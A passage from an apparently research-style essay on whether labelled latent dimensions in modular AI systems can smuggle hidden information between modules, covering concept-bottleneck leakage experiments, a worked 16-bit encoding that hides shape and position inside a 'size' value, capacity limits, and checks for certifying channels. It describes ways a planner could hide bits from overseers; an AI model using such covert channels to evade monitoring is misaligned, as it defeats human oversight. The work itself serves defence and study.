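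The calculation assumes that the viewer would notice every failure, which is doubtful. People in the study by Ross and colleagues rated thoroughly mixed dimensions about as sensible as the true factors. More pictures also don't help viewers notice a factor they aren't looking for. A radiologist checking a dimension named "patient position" may watch the lungs carefully and never think about the faint texture that identifies the scanner.

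Sometimes the pictures in a traversal can't show the problem. Leeb and colleagues point out that a VAE's decoder learns to filter out small variations in the code, because in training it has to produce the same image from many noisy samples. A slightly different "size" number may therefore give an identical picture. A controller that receives the number without the noise doesn't get this training, so it could respond to the difference.

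### What the receiving module can use

The controller multiplies the number by its weights without using the label "size". But extra information in the number matters only if the controller can use it, and the controller will normally learn to do so only if training rewards it.

How far a label can be trusted depends heavily on how the modules were trained. DARLA's designers froze its encoder before they trained the agent, so the encoder was never rewarded for helping the agent. Its "size" number may still contain some information about brightness, which the agent may learn to use, but it is unlikely to contain a secret plan, because the encoder doesn't plan anything. But when designers train two modules together, they reward any private format that improves the joint result.

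Cunningham gives a simple example in *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*. An autoencoder had to compress a string of binary digits into half as many numbers. Training also pushed each number towards one of the digits in the first half of the string. The encoder roughly matched those digits, but it stored the second half in small variations around them. A reader would see both 0.95 and 1.05 as a 1, but a decoder could treat them as different messages.

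Cunningham then trained eight such encoder-decoder pairs, froze the decoders, and trained a new encoder whose output went to a randomly chosen decoder in each batch. The decoders shared a format for the labelled digits, but each used its own format for the rest. The new encoder quickly learned to send the labelled half but mostly failed to send the hidden half. This supports the objection, since hidden information was useless to a decoder that used a different format.

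In a less encouraging follow-up, *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Cunningham trained concept bottleneck models to identify 200 bird species in photographs, using 109 named concepts. Joint training gave about 70% accuracy and sequential training about 40%, so the jointly trained models evidently encoded extra information in the concept numbers. When the second network of one model received the concept numbers of another, separately trained model, it did almost as well as with its own. Cunningham had expected the two models to encode the extra information differently.

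The second network of a sequentially trained model also did better with a jointly trained model's concept numbers than with the ones it had learned from, even though it had never been trained on the jointly trained model's numbers. Apparently the jointly trained model had learned to switch named concepts on and off in a way that the second network already associated with the right species. Training the second network separately, or freezing it, is therefore not enough to prevent it from using extra information in the concept numbers.

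All these models started from the same pretrained image network, which probably explains much of the agreement. Two models trained from scratch didn't share their hidden information in this way, though they were also far less accurate. In a modular system built today, several modules could easily come from the same pretrained model.

### How much room a label leaves

Size in dSprites takes six values, so a message that specifies it needs about 2.6 bits. If the encoder sends "size" as a 16-bit number, 13.4 bits are left over. The encoder could send

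$$M = 10{,}922\times\text{size} + 1{,}024\times\text{shape} + 32\times\text{column} + \text{row},$$

with size numbered from 0 to 5, shape from 0 to 2, and column and row from 0 to 31. This always fits into 16 bits. Dividing *M* by 10,922 and rounding down gives the correct size every time, and the correlation between *M* and size is 0.999. On a gauge, *M* would look like six levels with a slight jitter. Yet the number also specifies the shape and the exact position, which add 11.6 bits.

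The name "size" is accurate by every check a user would normally make. A real encoder may leave the spare room unused, and nobody has shown that networks tend to learn anything as tidy as *M*. The example shows only that the label wouldn't prevent a network from learning something like *M*.

Adding noise to the numbers a module sends can limit how much information they carry. In a VAE, a dimension's average KL penalty is an upper limit on the information in its noisy samples, because the penalty equals that information plus a term that is never negative. If the penalty on the dimension labelled "size" averages 2.5 nats, its samples contain at most 3.6 bits. If 2.6 of those bits are needed to give the size exactly, at most 1.0 bit remains for anything else. This limit holds only on average over the data used to measure the penalty, and only if the controller receives the noisy samples. People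 usually pass on the means instead, which have no noise.

Designers can also penalise the information that the concept layer keeps about the input while preserving what the task needs, as Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) do in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. This discourages leakage, but a training penalty doesn't strictly limit what the layer can pass on for a new input.

Rounding gives a firmer limit. Suppose the encoder may send only six values, and the value it sends is wrong for a fraction *e* of images. Whatever else the message *M* contains, given the true size, is at most

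$$H(M\mid\text{size}) \;\le\; h(e) + e\log_2 5, \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

With 1% errors the limit is 0.10 bits per message, and with 5% errors it is 0.40 bits. If the value is always right, the size fully determines the message, so no other information can pass. The limit holds even if nobody has listed the other factors, but it depends on the error rate for the inputs that actually occur. It also applies to each message separately, so a thousand messages at 0.10 bits each could carry about 100 bits, or a dozen characters of text.

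This reasoning works for a module that reports a fact about the world, but less well for a planner, which chooses what to send. If eight routes are equally good, a planner can convey three bits by choosing one of them, even though every number in the message is labelled correctly. Written plans have the same weakness, since ten places where either of two words would do can carry ten bits. Drexler's design probably helps somewhat, because independent critics help select among many proposals and the planner can't be sure which one will be selected.

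### Checks on a label

The simplest check is to try to predict every other known factor from the named dimension. Someone who has labels for brightness, position and shape can train a probe for each. Even an accurate "size" dimension will predict vertical position if large objects tend to be near the bottom of the picture, so the probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline that uses the true size. The dimension should predict position no better than the true size does. Parisini and colleagues include a similar comparison in their score for leakage between concepts.

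A probe may fail to predict a factor only because the probe is too simple. The correlation between *M* and shape is below 0.05, so a linear probe would find almost nothing, even though the exact value of *M* completely determines the shape. Training a probe also requires labels for the factor.

If someone can control the images, a better check is to vary one factor while the rest stay fixed. The "size" reading should change when only the size changes and stay the same when only the brightness changes. The check should compare whole distributions of readings, not just their averages, because a reading could average 0.5 for both bright and dark objects but scatter ten times as much for the dark ones. Marconato and colleagues generalise the robustness measure of Suter and colleagues in this way. The check is easy in a simulator but hard with photographs, because few people can change only the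 lighting in a scene. It can also miss effects that appear only when two factors change together.

Testers can partly address this by leaving some combinations out of training, such as large objects in the lower left corner, and checking whether the readings are still accurate there. This can reveal a dimension that relied on a correlation in the training data, as with the agent whose code mixed object type with room. But twenty yes-or-no factors have over a million combinations, so a test can cover only a small part of them. Testers can also combine only factors that somebody has recorded. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (2026), which specifies interfaces between independently developed modules, warns of "reliance on compatibility claims that exceed the evaluated conditions".

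Retraining with other seeds shows whether a dimension is stable. If two runs give clearly different readings for the same images, at least one reading contains something besides size, though it may only be noise or a different scale. Identifying the factor responsible again requires labels. Agreement is even harder to interpret, because separate runs can contain the same hidden information, as the bird models did. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to one model weakened the match but didn't remove it. Giving the concept labels a very different weight in training changed the format of the hidden information much more, so retraining should vary the settings as well as the seed.

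Cunningham also found that the extra information tended to go into concepts that were nearly always absent or nearly always present, so those are good places to look for it first. These concepts have plenty of unused capacity, since a label that hardly ever changes conveys very little.

Unlike the other four checks, substitution can detect an effect of factors that nobody has labelled or thought of. The tester replaces the named numbers with the true labels and measures whether the receiving module becomes less accurate. If the module relied on any other information in the numbers, removing that information should reduce its accuracy. The tester needs labels only for the named concepts.

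In the bird experiment, accuracy fell from about 70% to 15% for jointly trained models and from about 40% to 30% for sequentially trained ones. Models whose second network had learned from the true labels reached about 50% with those labels. So the jointly trained models depended heavily on information that the concept names didn't cover. The experiment revealed this without anyone having to specify what that information was.

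But a drop in accuracy can have other causes. The bird labels are inconsistent between photographs of the same species, and a network trained on graded confidences may perform badly when given only zeros and ones. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that when graded values predict the answer better than yes-or-no labels, the list of concepts may be irrelevant to the task or need refining with an expert's help. The drop is a reason to run the other checks, which may find the cause.

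Even if accuracy doesn't fall, there may be extra information that this receiver doesn't use but a different one might later. A rare signal could also go unnoticed, since if the receiver acted on a hidden message in one case out of 10,000, average accuracy would change by at most 0.01 percentage points. Comparing the receiver's individual outputs before and after the substitution is safer, but it still covers only the inputs tested.

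### Describing, steering and certifying

How much of this testing a label needs depends on what someone wants to do with it.

A label used for description only has to identify what a dimension mostly follows. Accuracy on labelled examples that resemble the data in use is usually enough evidence for that. If an operator acts on single readings, as with an alarm for small objects, the evidence should also show that the reading stays the same when other factors change.

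*Steering* means changing the number in order to change what the system does. Evidence that a label can be trusted for steering has to come from making such changes and recording all their effects, including those the name doesn't suggest. Mueller and colleagues found that good disentanglement scores didn't predict selective steering. They also cite earlier work in which the features that detected a concept in the input differed from those that controlled it in the output. In a modular system, a traversal shows only how the decoder responds, not how the controller does, because the controller is a separate network. Someone who plans to adjust "size" should raise it in a few hundred recorded situations and log what the controller does each time.

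*Certifying* means establishing that nothing else passes through the number. The modular proposals need this to rule out hidden plans, and Conjecture asks for it by requiring that the parts don't leak. Accurate description and clean steering don't establish this. The number *M* describes size perfectly, and adding 10,922 to it raises the size by one step without changing the shape or position it encodes, but it still carries 11.6 bits about other things.

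A certificate must start from a limit on the channel, such as a small set of allowed values or noise that the sending module can't remove. It also needs an error rate measured against true labels under the conditions of use. If a module chooses its own messages, the designers must also count the acceptable choices. They must account for every other route between the modules, including the other nine numbers, any shared memory and the timing of the messages. Hyland and colleagues raise the related problem that a central coordinator with unrestricted access to information and tools could recreate the single opaque system that the modules were meant to replace.

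Certification would be easy for the size of a dSprites object, because the controller needs only six values. It gets harder when a concept needs more values. A module that sends a position to the nearest millimetre needs many, and the last few digits could carry a message unless somebody can measure the true position just as precisely.
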